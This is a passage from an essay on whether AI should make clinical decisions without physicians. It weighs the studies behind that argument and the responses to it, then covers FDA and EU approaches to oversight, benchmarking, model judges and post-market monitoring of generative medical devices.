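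They argue that AI is becoming better than physicians at these tasks, and that a less accurate reviewer tends to make a more accurate system worse. Their evidence for the first claim includes 377 complex cases in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first 60% of the time. Internal medicine physicians did so 15.9% of the time on a subset of those cases. They also cite 159 simulated encounters in which AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment 90% of the time, compared with 37% for primary care physicians.

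The second step relies on Goh's diagnostic trial and the meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The essay also cites algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from software. According to epocrates, this aversion appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

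This evidence makes the argument plausible, but it comes mostly from written cases and simulations. The essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear AI advantage, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is a fair reason not to judge today's models by those studies, but the essay's own evidence for the second step includes GPT-4. Improvements in the models also don't show whether physicians have become better or worse at using them. Presenting the advice differently, or training based on physicians' own past rejections, might change the result.

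Two of the four also have money at stake. Epocrates and Fitt Insider between them report that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a good reason to want independent trials before anyone removes the physician, though they don't make the argument wrong.

Some physicians reacted angrily. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians must stay in the loop for now, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Patients' wishes matter, but they don't show who makes fewer mistakes. Prasad, another physician, thought the essay's central claim "absolutely possible". In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argued for caution based on medicine's decades of experience improving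 the quality of care.

Wachter agrees that AI will often beat physicians when it has a curated set of facts, and that physicians may sometimes get in the way. But he doubts that AI can get those facts from patients itself, citing an Oxford study in which lay people using AI did much worse at diagnosis than AI given written cases. He also thinks physicians contribute much besides choosing diagnoses and treatments, and that patients will continue to value those contributions.

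Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in Wachter's post *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that the lay people in the Oxford study were describing somebody else's symptoms. One participant read "the worst headache of my life" but told the AI system about a "bad headache". A patient might describe her own symptoms more accurately to an autonomous system, so the study is weak evidence about such a system.

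Zeltzer and colleagues studied 461 real visits in which AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients and could read the AI's recommendations, but their own were still rated lower. This study is more relevant than another set of vignettes because the AI gathered the facts itself. However, the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, so the result doesn't show that they considered its advice and wrongly rejected it. The comparison also depends on how well the raters could judge treatments that the physicians had not chosen.

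Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman defend the physician's role on different grounds in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI increasingly matches or beats doctors at diagnosis. But they argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions, however accurate AI becomes, because somebody has to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the outcome. This is a reason to keep a physician responsible, but being responsible does not make her better at finding errors. For example, she could discuss treatment goals with the patient while the hospital checks the tool's diagnosis another way.

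### What regulators assume about the professional

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. The software is also supposed to support the professional's judgement rather than replace or direct it.

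The exemption assumes that the professional can recognise a bad recommendation once she sees the reasons for it, but this depends on what she knows. If the tool lists the woman's family history and lack of hives, an allergist can judge whether they support icatibant, but a physician who believes that adrenaline works in hereditary angioedema can read the same reasons and still reject the drug. Jabbour's study is another reason for caution, since seeing part of the basis for a prediction did little to help clinicians resist a biased one.

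On 18 August 2026 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency asks whether a tool might carry a different risk when generalists use it instead of specialists. It also considers assigning a higher risk to measurements and laboratory-type results that users often can't verify, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

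The FDA's discussion paper is not guidance and does not change any rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. Generative devices have few precedents. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, apparently none of them generative. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, which was cleared in December 2025 and uses a language model for conversation but a fixed protocol for medical decisions.

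The EU puts more emphasis on the person doing the checking. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output. Organisations using these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties. The Lahore trial suggests that awareness and training alone may not be enough.

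### Comparators, model judges and supervising agents

The FDA is considering testing generative tools somewhat as medicine tests doctors, with benchmarks followed by confirmation in realistic conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the tool runs during normal care but nobody sees its advice. The hospital would then have the clinician's independent decision and the tool's recommendation for the same patient. A later test would have to measure how clinicians respond to the advice when they can see it.

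The paper suggests comparing AI tools with either a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or "a median clinician in practice", as quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Neither works well as the answer key for a system that outperforms both. If the panel's consensus defines the right answer, the panel scores 100% and no tool can beat it. A fair comparison needs to mark both the tool and the clinicians against a better source, such as a later test result.

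The FDA's older statistical guidance on diagnostic tests recommends reporting only agreement when there is no adequate reference standard. Applying the same rule to decision support would stop developers from presenting agreement with generalists as accuracy.

Under the discussion paper, expert adjudicators should also be independent of both the company seeking authorisation and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, quotes it as stating that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics takes this to mean that companies may use a model as judge if it is independent, qualified and validated against a sample marked by people, though the validation condition is its own reading. Corporate independence is a sensible rule against conflicts of interest, but it doesn't ensure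 that the judge's errors are independent of the system's, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Once a tool is on the market, a company could retest it regularly, have independent clinicians review samples of its answers, and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA recognises these agents would also need evaluation. Planted errors and random audits by specialists could test them, as they can other AI judges.

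The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a tool goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the agency has suggested this exchange for other devices but has in practice been reluctant to make it. The exchange would be risky if the monitoring relied mainly on clinicians' reports, because clinicians can't report errors they don't recognise.

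Updates make monitoring harder. A company can describe certain changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan, then make them later without a new submission. According to Covington, such plans appeared as early as 2020. They suit changes that a company can specify beforehand, but a tool built on another developer's model may change when that developer updates the model. The FDA suggests repeating the original benchmarks after a change.

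Benchmarks on the tool alone would not show whether clinicians still catch its errors. Suppose an update halves the number of bad recommendations from 100 to 50 per 1,000, but clinicians now correct only 10% of them instead of 60%. The number of bad recommendations reaching patients then rises from 40 to 45. The hospital would detect this rise only by again recording its clinicians' first decisions, the new version's advice and what the clinicians finally did.
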